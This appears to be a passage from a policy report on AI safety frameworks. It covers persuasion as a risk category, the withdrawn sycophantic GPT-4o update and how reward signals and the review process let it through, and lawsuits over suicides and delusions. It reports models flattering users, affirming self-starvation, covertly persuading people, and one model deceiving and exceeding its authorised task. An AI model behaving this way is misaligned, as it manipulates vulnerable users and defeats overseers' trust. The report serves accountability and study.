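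Google has since made the measurements more thorough. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants made simulated investments and others chose between dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health, and success in one field didn't predict success in another. King cautions that behaviour in a controlled study may not carry over to real life. The studies weaken the claim that nobody can test for manipulation before release, though choosing a supplement is very different from harm on a severe scale.

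It is less clear that having the category has made Google's models more careful. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how often models try to persuade someone of an extreme view, whether or not they succeed. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases on unambiguously harmful topics. When FAR.AI tested newer models, the rate on such topics had fallen to almost zero for GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini had become worse.

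OpenAI's models therefore improved after it dropped the category, while Google's got worse around the time it added one. The comparison covers a handful of models that also differed in many other ways, but it offers some support for OpenAI's claim that training and a model spec can deal with part of the problem.

### The European code and xAI

The European Union's final code of practice requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, the EU had seemed to be heading in the same direction. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were worried about the latest draft of the code, which had changed testing for disinformation and threats to democracy from mandatory to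 voluntary.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer might write to follow the code, though METR warns that the draft may not comply in every detail. The draft defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. For each risk, the developer sets measurable tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and decides which safeguards each tier needs. The developer may release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

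Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four. In METR's version, the developer reviews possible harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, then selects any further risks that need full analysis. It considers how fast a harm would develop, how easily someone could remedy it, how many people use the model and how the model tends to behave. It must publish its reasons for including or excluding each risk.

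Emotional dependence has a better chance of qualifying this way than under OpenAI's five criteria. OpenAI's rule automatically excludes a harm that is both gradual and remediable, whereas here speed and remediability are only factors to weigh. Deaths that occur one at a time among a billion users could qualify in principle. But the developer still chooses which harms to include, and it can leave out one that it doesn't expect to significantly affect society.

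The version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) that took effect on 30 June adopts the same four risks and credits the code for its terminology. Its description of harmful manipulation is almost word for word the one in Google's framework. xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and to releasing a model only if the risks are acceptable. The framework has separate subsections on xAI's approach to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none on manipulation. xAI has committed to assessing the risk of manipulation without specifying what result would count as a failure.

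OpenAI also covers persuasion again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet European and Californian rules, but not in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI and xAI probably brought the category back more because of regulation than because they changed their minds about the danger.

### How persuasive are models now?

Models have become much more persuasive since OpenAI tested GPT-4o. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

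On OpenAI's 2023 scale, this is well above Medium, which required only the persuasiveness of a typical op-ed or a random person. It may or may not reach High, which describes someone who can change a whole country. Such people usually have followers, allies and airtime as well as good arguments, and an experiment on conversations can't show whether a model would acquire them. But OpenAI originally worried that models would make skilled persuasion almost free, and that part of its forecast now looks right.

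Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested a slower and more secretive approach on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade the user.

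This result is partly reassuring about a possibility OpenAI raised in early 2025, that repeated exposure might matter more than a persuasive piece of writing. But the experiment covered only one policy, and people may not discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. It also didn't test emotional reliance. Even a one-point shift could matter in a close election if a company influenced tens of millions of voters this way, although a change in someone's opinion of a policy doesn't necessarily change their vote.

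The larger effect is also limited, because in everyday life people can decline to talk to a chatbot that is plainly trying to change their mind, or hear the other side afterwards. A campaign would have to get voters to take part, and its opponents could use the same models.

The two experiments make it difficult to justify excluding persuasion on the grounds that models aren't good at it or that researchers can't measure it. It is still uncertain whether persuasion could cause severe harm in OpenAI's sense. Changes in donations and policy opinions are far less serious than thousands of deaths, and nobody has shown that a persuasive model could produce a disaster too quickly for anyone to respond. On this evidence, persuasion should at least have become a research category in 2025. There is now a reasonable case for testing it before every major release, as Google does, but a weaker case for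 stopping a release because a model is persuasive.

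## Why did OpenAI's review let a sycophantic model through?

On 24 April 2025, nine days after dropping persuasion from its safety framework, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within a week. It had passed a multi-stage review, even though some testers had sensed a problem.

OpenAI explained the episode twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from 29 April, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. Three days later, it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the training and the review in much more detail. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later added employees' recollections in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article that drew on interviews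 with more than 40 current and former staff.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a more worrying example from Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about going hungry. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

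Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. This reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### How the training produced flattery

OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of data, then trains it further on examples of ideal answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

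The score is a weighted combination of several "reward signals", which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the model spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

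OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave its reward signals, but invented numbers show how a thumbs signal can tip the total toward flattery. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.58. If it makes up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever the thumbs signal makes up more than 37.5%, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed and nobody at the company has decided to make the model flatter users.

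The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company suspects that together they made the model sycophantic. It found cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Researchers had known about this danger for years. One described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Anthropic concluded in a 2024 paper that human preference judgments probably help make AI assistants sycophantic (cited in Fortune, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the thumbs data this way before, even though it had collected the data for a couple of years (Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what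 we missed with sycophancy*).

### What each stage of the review checked

The update was about the fifth major revision of GPT-4o in a year, and OpenAI had a routine for reviewing them. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Staff called the eventual winner "HH".

| Stage | What it measured | What it found | Could it block the launch? |
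|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results | OpenAI gives no rule |
| Expert hands-on checks | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the model spec | Some testers thought it felt "slightly off" | Only if decision-makers chose to act on them |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure | Yes, for the tests of malicious use |
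| Frontier-risk tests | Ability to cause severe harm, such as through cyberattacks or biological weapons | OpenAI reports no result for this update | Yes, if a model crosses a framework threshold |
| Small user trial | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked the model | OpenAI gives no rule |

The offline tests use a fixed set of questions, and OpenAI treats the results as a rough guide to how useful a model will be. None of these tests tracked sycophancy. A model can solve equations and write working code while telling every user that their ideas are brilliant, so good scores did not rule out sycophancy.

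The safety tests had a similar gap. The tests that could block a release mainly checked whether a model would help someone do harm, but the user in a sycophantic conversation usually has no bad intentions. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them mostly to track progress. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance and "mirroring", in which a model copies the user's manner, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

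The frontier-risk tests could not have caught the sycophancy even if OpenAI had run them on this update, because they measure only dangerous capabilities.

In the small user trial (an A/B test), OpenAI gave some users the new model, HH, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI took this as good news. But the trial was a poor check on the model's training because it measured thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just used in that training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the trial.

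Only the hands-on checks, the least formal stage of the review, produced a warning. In these checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced designers who knew the model spec talked to the model at length and judged how it behaved.

### A missing category or a warning overruled?

OpenAI may have missed the harm because its review had no category for it, or its leaders may have been warned and still chosen a product that users liked. Good evidence supports both explanations.

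OpenAI's explanation leans towards the first. It called its review of general behaviour "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it already tracked. It also admitted that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. If nobody has to measure a harm, the people who notice it can offer only their impressions, and here OpenAI had to weigh those impressions against statistics from thousands of conversations.

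Testing for sycophancy was already technically possible. Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own. So OpenAI's review lacked one because the company had prioritized other work.

OpenAI's model spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and employees had discussed the problem by name. But the release process didn't include a test for it or any requirement to act on a bad result.

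The second explanation is that OpenAI overrode its testers' concerns just before the launch. OpenAI says it considered whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the user trial over the testers' vibe checks.

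That decision looks worse if the warning was clear, and accounts differ on how clear it was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH "off" and too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

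Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never reached the formal test results. The employees may also have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were, since they spoke after the update had failed in public. OpenAI also had reason to describe the warning as vague. In both accounts, the people making the decision knew that some of their most experienced testers were uneasy.

Commercial pressure probably mattered too. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. Returning users may well be getting something useful from the product, as OpenAI argues, but that share also rises when a chatbot is good at flattering people. The trial had no measure that could distinguish usefulness from flattery.

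The strongest evidence that OpenAI put other goals ahead of reducing sycophancy is what it did after launching HH. It replaced HH with "GG", a version from late March, which it publicly called more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. It made this choice knowing about the problem, although without a test for sycophancy it couldn't easily tell how much worse GG was than older versions.

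This also complicates OpenAI's argument for narrow frameworks, which is that it can correct gradual harms after release. It corrected HH within days, but HH was so absurd that users posted examples to make fun of it. GG flattered people less conspicuously and kept doing so as the default model while some users were having mental health crises in their conversations with ChatGPT.

On balance, the lack of a sycophancy test explains why the testers' warning was weak, and leaders overrode it because they gave more weight to the user data. A sycophancy score would have given the testers a number to set against the results of the user trial, but without a rule tying the launch decision to that score, the same leaders might still have launched. A new category in the safety framework would probably not have helped, because the framework didn't normally apply to incremental updates and it would have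 been hard to show that sycophancy met its five criteria. OpenAI could fix the fault in its ordinary release process without changing the framework, and it promised to do so.

### What OpenAI promised

Most importantly, OpenAI said it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each release and let problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality block a launch. It committed to stopping a launch on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". If OpenAI had followed that rule in April, the unease about HH could have been enough to stop its release.

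This promise is demanding, because testers will nearly always find something they dislike in a new model. It is also vague, because OpenAI did not explain how serious or how widely shared a concern has to be before it stops a release. The company still makes the decision itself, and no outside body checks whether it has kept the promise.

Other promises were easier to carry out. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its offline tests and user trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance, and had published release notes with little detail, because it expected the update to be subtle.

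In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to let users choose between several default personalities. By late November 2025, users could pick options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The choice may please people who found the flattery irritating, but it does little for someone who enjoys the flattery and is being harmed by it.

### Has OpenAI kept its word?

OpenAI began measuring sycophancy within a few months. While training GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on a fixed set of messages, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were less common from the main GPT-5 model than from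 GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

These are large improvements, and they show that OpenAI could treat sycophancy as an engineering problem once it decided to. But the company was now training the model to do well on much the same kind of score that it used to judge the result. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critical commentary on the release, warns that this could eventually teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice, though it welcomes the change in the short term because the flattery had been so extreme. The trials with real users are somewhat reassuring, but they also depend on a grader recognising sycophancy.

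Tests for emotional reliance took longer. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI called emotional reliance important but hard to measure and was still consulting clinicians about its definitions. By October it had built two tests, one for emotional reliance and one for conversations with users who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. It ran them on the version of GPT-5 that had been ChatGPT's default since August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that only 51% of that version's answers complied with company policy on emotional reliance, and 27% on mental health. After an update on 3 October, the figures were 98% and 93%.

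OpenAI built these tests around cases its models had handled badly, so the low scores aren't representative of ordinary conversations. But the company had released a new default model three months after its promises without being able to measure these problems first.

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, is a better test of what "blocking" means. By then, the pre-release review included both new tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the Instant version did slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance. The Thinking version improved on mental health but slipped on emotional reliance. OpenAI released both and promised to investigate further. The addendum gives no score for sycophancy.

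The decision was defensible. The declines were slight, and Instant still did better than the August model on both tests. In early trials with users, Thinking clearly improved on emotional reliance, while Instant's apparent decline was statistically uncertain. A company that blocked every release over any small decline would rarely release anything. But OpenAI seems to have considered the test results without being bound by them, and it published no minimum score, so readers can't tell how far the results would have had to fall before it stopped the launch.

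OpenAI was also still under commercial pressure. In October, Turley had declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The next month, OpenAI presented GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its earlier chat model. There is no direct evidence that the memo affected the decision to release it, but OpenAI had been under the same kind of pressure when it made its mistake in April. *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, a review whose title uses slang for "flatters", also highlighted the declines on mental health and emotional reliance.

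OpenAI's tests have since become more realistic. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes. Graders check every answer, whereas in the standard tests they check only the last one. This matters because flattery and dependence often build up over many exchanges. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before most employees can use it as a coding agent.

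In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

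Deception was one of the behaviours that OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to treat as blocking, so this is evidence that the promise had some effect. But the case differs from HH in two ways. First, OpenAI had test results, whereas in 2025 it had only testers' impressions. Second, a model that exceeds its instructions while doing office work or writing software causes problems for the customers who pay for that work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back, whereas with a flattering model the commercial incentive is to release it.

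OpenAI discards many candidate versions before each update, and it could have rejected others for sycophancy. Outsiders wouldn't know unless OpenAI told them, because they see only the versions it releases.

### Sycophancy across the industry

Independent measurements suggest that the problem went well beyond one update at one company. Cheng (2025) introduced a way to measure "social sycophancy", which includes flattering a person as well as agreeing with their stated beliefs. For example, if someone writes that they think they did something wrong, a model can flatter them by disagreeing and reassuring them that their actions made sense. This kind of sycophancy is harder for developers to spot because personal questions often have no correct answer to check against.

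Cheng and colleagues published results in *Science* in 2026 for eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to The Decoder, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so 38 to 55 percentage points more often, or 77% to 94% of the time. When one person asked whether it was acceptable to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins, the most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o began by talking about the person's intentions.

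These results weaken the idea that a single bad decision at OpenAI caused the problem, since companies with different review processes all released models that validated users far more than other people did. They are less useful for judging OpenAI's later record, because the OpenAI model tested was GPT-4o, which the company's promises were meant to improve on. Researchers also use "sycophancy" for different behaviours, from giving in on a factual question to praising a poor decision, so a low sycophancy score on OpenAI's own test doesn't show that a model would do well on Cheng's.

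## Which process dealt with suicide, delusion and dependence among users?

Families and former users have sued several companies over suicides, delusions and emotional dependence that they blame on chatbots. Character.AI and similar firms made companion chatbots, which people use for an ongoing personal or romantic relationship. These firms had no safety framework. OpenAI made a general-purpose assistant that some people came to treat as a companion, and its safety framework didn't address these harms.

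Both kinds of company relied on their ordinary processes, such as safety training, product review and monitoring, to protect users. OpenAI's processes covered suicide before the first of these lawsuits against it, but the company had no standard release test for delusion or emotional dependence until October 2025.

### Companion chatbots without a safety framework

Character.AI lets people talk to fictional characters, many created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, according to Fortune (2026). He died by suicide in February 2024.

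His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She alleged that the company had designed its product to draw children into intense relationships, and that it did too little when her son wrote about killing himself. She also sued Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had hired them back and licensed the company's technology.

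Character.AI offered its condolences and said it had added messages directing users to a crisis line. In court, it argued that the US constitution protected its chatbots' output as speech. Google replied that it had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she did not rule on whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

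The parties agreed to settle on 7 January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. The same defendants settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They didn't disclose the terms, and Fortune found no admission of liability in the filings.

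Neither Character.AI nor the maker of Replika, a rival companion app, is among the twelve developers that METR listed as having a safety framework. But a typical framework probably would not have helped Setzer. Frameworks mostly test whether an advanced model has a dangerous capability, and even a fairly weak model can hold a romantic conversation with a child.

The most important decision was a product change that Character.AI announced in October 2025, a year after Garcia sued. The company said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It could have made that choice before its first launch, without new research, if its product reviewers had judged the risk to children unacceptable.

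### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the chatbot became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. They also allege that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. If so, OpenAI had a category for the harm and a working detector, but no adequate procedure for acting on the flags.

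In an amended complaint that October, the family also alleged that OpenAI had twice relaxed its written rules on self-harm in the year before Adam's death. In one of these changes, they say, OpenAI instructed the model to keep talking to a user in distress instead of refusing. A reasonable argument for such a rule is that a chatbot that abruptly ends a conversation may leave a suicidal person alone. But the rule makes the quality of every later answer far more important.

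*OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI denied the allegations. In a November 2025 court filing, the company argued that Adam had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for minors and banned users from getting around its safeguards.

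The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give dangerous answers in between. The argument about terms of use may matter in court, but it is a poor defence of the company's safety processes, since a suicidal teenager is unlikely to stop using a product because the terms forbid it.

Seven more plaintiffs sued in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a court had combined several cases into a single proceeding in California. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, on the grounds that a first complaint often leaves out relevant circumstances.

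The later complaints allege harms including delusion, attempted suicide and death. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced more suits in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

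Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June. They mainly allege that the company told the public its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite encouragement of suicide, paranoia and delusions, as well as bad medical advice. They treat the products' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to keep people using them and make those people dependent.

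These were still allegations in October 2026. Nine state courts were due to consider many of the same claims, and Tech Justice Law expected its new cases to become part of the California proceeding.

The states' approach matters to safety teams even before any ruling, because a company's own test results could become evidence of deception if they show that a protection it advertises is weak. Company lawyers therefore have a stronger reason to read those results before a launch, but the same risk might tempt a company to promise less or test less.

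### How many users show signs of distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who showed signs of three problems in a given week. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* converted the shares into numbers of people, using Sam Altman's claim that month of 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
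|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added. For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

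OpenAI warned that these estimates might change materially, because rare events are hard to count. Suppose that 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and that an automated detector finds 90% of them, or 630. If the detector also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, so most of the people it flags will not have shown these signs. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the people who did. OpenAI didn't publish error rates for its detectors, so outsiders can't tell how far off the totals might be.

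Even accurate figures would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. About one in twenty American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, so a service used by hundreds of millions of people will have many suicidal users. Some of them may have found ChatGPT helpful.

Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, discusses a New York Times article in which Steven Adler responded to the figures. Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, objected that OpenAI had published no earlier figures for comparison. If the figures had risen after the company released a more flattering model and fallen after it withdrew that model, this would have been useful evidence that the model was a cause.

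OpenAI could produce better evidence. It already gives new models to some users before others, and if it chooses those users at random, it can compare later signs of distress in the two groups. Any large difference would probably be due to the model. The company has used early trials to compare how well its models respond to people in distress, but those comparisons don't show whether a model makes distress more common.

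### Does talking to a chatbot make people lonelier?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial of ChatGPT use before the lawsuits against OpenAI began, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of subject. Participants reported their loneliness, their contact with other people and their dependence on the chatbot.

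In a randomised trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This finding is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. Lonely people may have chosen to talk to it for longer.

The trial gives better evidence about the kinds of conversation, since the researchers did assign those at random. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than conversations on subjects they chose themselves, but tended to make them less dependent. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

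The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so it couldn't measure the overall effect of using one. It also lasted only four weeks and included no children. Many of the lawsuits concern people who talked to a chatbot intensively for months, and an average over ordinary adults could easily hide serious harm to a few of them. In a companion study of real ChatGPT use, Phang and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations.

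There is also evidence of benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that a session with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. Their longest experiment lasted a week, so it could not show whether people who find comfort in a chatbot become more isolated over a year because they stop making the effort to see friends.

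A correlation between heavy chatbot use and loneliness could arise because lonely people turn to chatbots, because chatbots make people lonelier, or because something else, such as depression or a move to a new town, leads to both. Researchers could learn more by following the same people over several years, or by paying some heavy users to stop for a few months and comparing them with others who carry on.

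The research supports treating heavy use as a warning sign, but nobody has established how much loneliness or dependence chatbots cause across the population. That uncertainty is no excuse for giving a bad answer to someone who is suicidal or delusional, because a company can recognise and correct such an answer without knowing the size of the wider effect.

### How the harm acquired an owner at OpenAI

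OpenAI handled suicide, delusion and dependence differently from one another. It describes its tests for suicide and self-harm as "longstanding", so someone was already responsible for running them. It was still researching emotional reliance when it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI published a post admitting that its safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive situations. The first weakness it listed was in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages it might give an answer its training was supposed to prevent. A test of short exchanges would miss this failure.

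A week later, OpenAI set out a 120-day plan that included sending some conversations with people in acute distress to its slower reasoning models. The company said the work was already under way, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The GPT-5 system card, published before the lawsuit, partly supports this claim because it mentions the consultations with clinicians. But the timing suggests that the suit at least made the work more urgent.

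OpenAI introduced parental controls in September and an improved default model on 3 October. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, grading the AI's actual answers or advising on policy. On 27 October, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models. It also revised its model spec to tell models explicitly to support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming delusions.

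This was the clearest change in who was responsible. Somebody now had to test each new model for emotional dependence, so an employee worried about it could point to a score, when previously they could mostly point to research in progress.

OpenAI reported that the October update had cut poor responses in real conversations by 65–80%, counting a response as poor if it didn't fully comply with the company's own guidelines. OpenAI also measured the improvement in two other ways.

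| Subject | Fall in poor responses in real conversations | Fall when clinicians graded hard cases | Automated score on hard cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians found smaller improvements, partly because their baseline was different. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns use the August version of GPT-5, which was already better than GPT-4o in some respects. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so an automated score of 97% is better evidence that the model closely follows OpenAI's guidelines than that experts agree on the best answer.

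The August version did best on suicide, which OpenAI had been testing for longest, and worst on psychosis and mania. The three sets of questions may differ in difficulty, but the pattern fits the idea that regular testing encourages a company to fix the problems it measures.

A fall in poor responses also does not show how much harm fell. If 80% fewer answers encourage dependence, the number of dependent users could fall by much less, especially among people already attached to the chatbot. OpenAI has not published figures on what happened to these users afterwards.

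In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* presented an open test that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts and that other companies can use on their own models. Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. MentalHealthBench also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and helping someone else in trouble, so it includes conversations in which nobody is in crisis but bad advice could still do damage.

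The *Community Safety Report* that OpenAI promised on 30 October 2026 will instead deal with preventing violence, and the first edition will appear in early 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. The report may not include new figures on delusion or dependence. OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on seriously harming another person.

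### Which of these measures can stop a release?

Only the standard tests happen when they could easily stop a new model's release. OpenAI describes them as part of its safety review before deployment, but a worse result doesn't automatically block a launch, as the release of GPT-5.1 showed.

| Measure | What it does | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance | Score a model's answers to difficult conversations | Possibly, but OpenAI has published no passing score |
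| Measurements of real conversations | Estimate how often problems occur among users | Not the first trial, though they could delay a wider launch |
| Clinicians' reviews | Help define and grade good answers | OpenAI has announced no veto for them |
| Parental controls, age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens | Change what some users see and alert some parents | No |
| MentalHealthBench | Lets anyone compare models | No, unless a company adopts a passing score |
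| *Community Safety Report* | Informs the public about violence prevention | No |

OpenAI says its standard tests are close to a worst case, often using very long conversations that already contain bad answers from older models. The live measurements show how common a problem is among real users and can reveal changes in how people use the product. A good blocking rule would probably need both, because a model might do slightly worse in extreme cases but cause fewer problems overall, or do well in the tests but fail in a common situation that nobody thought to include.

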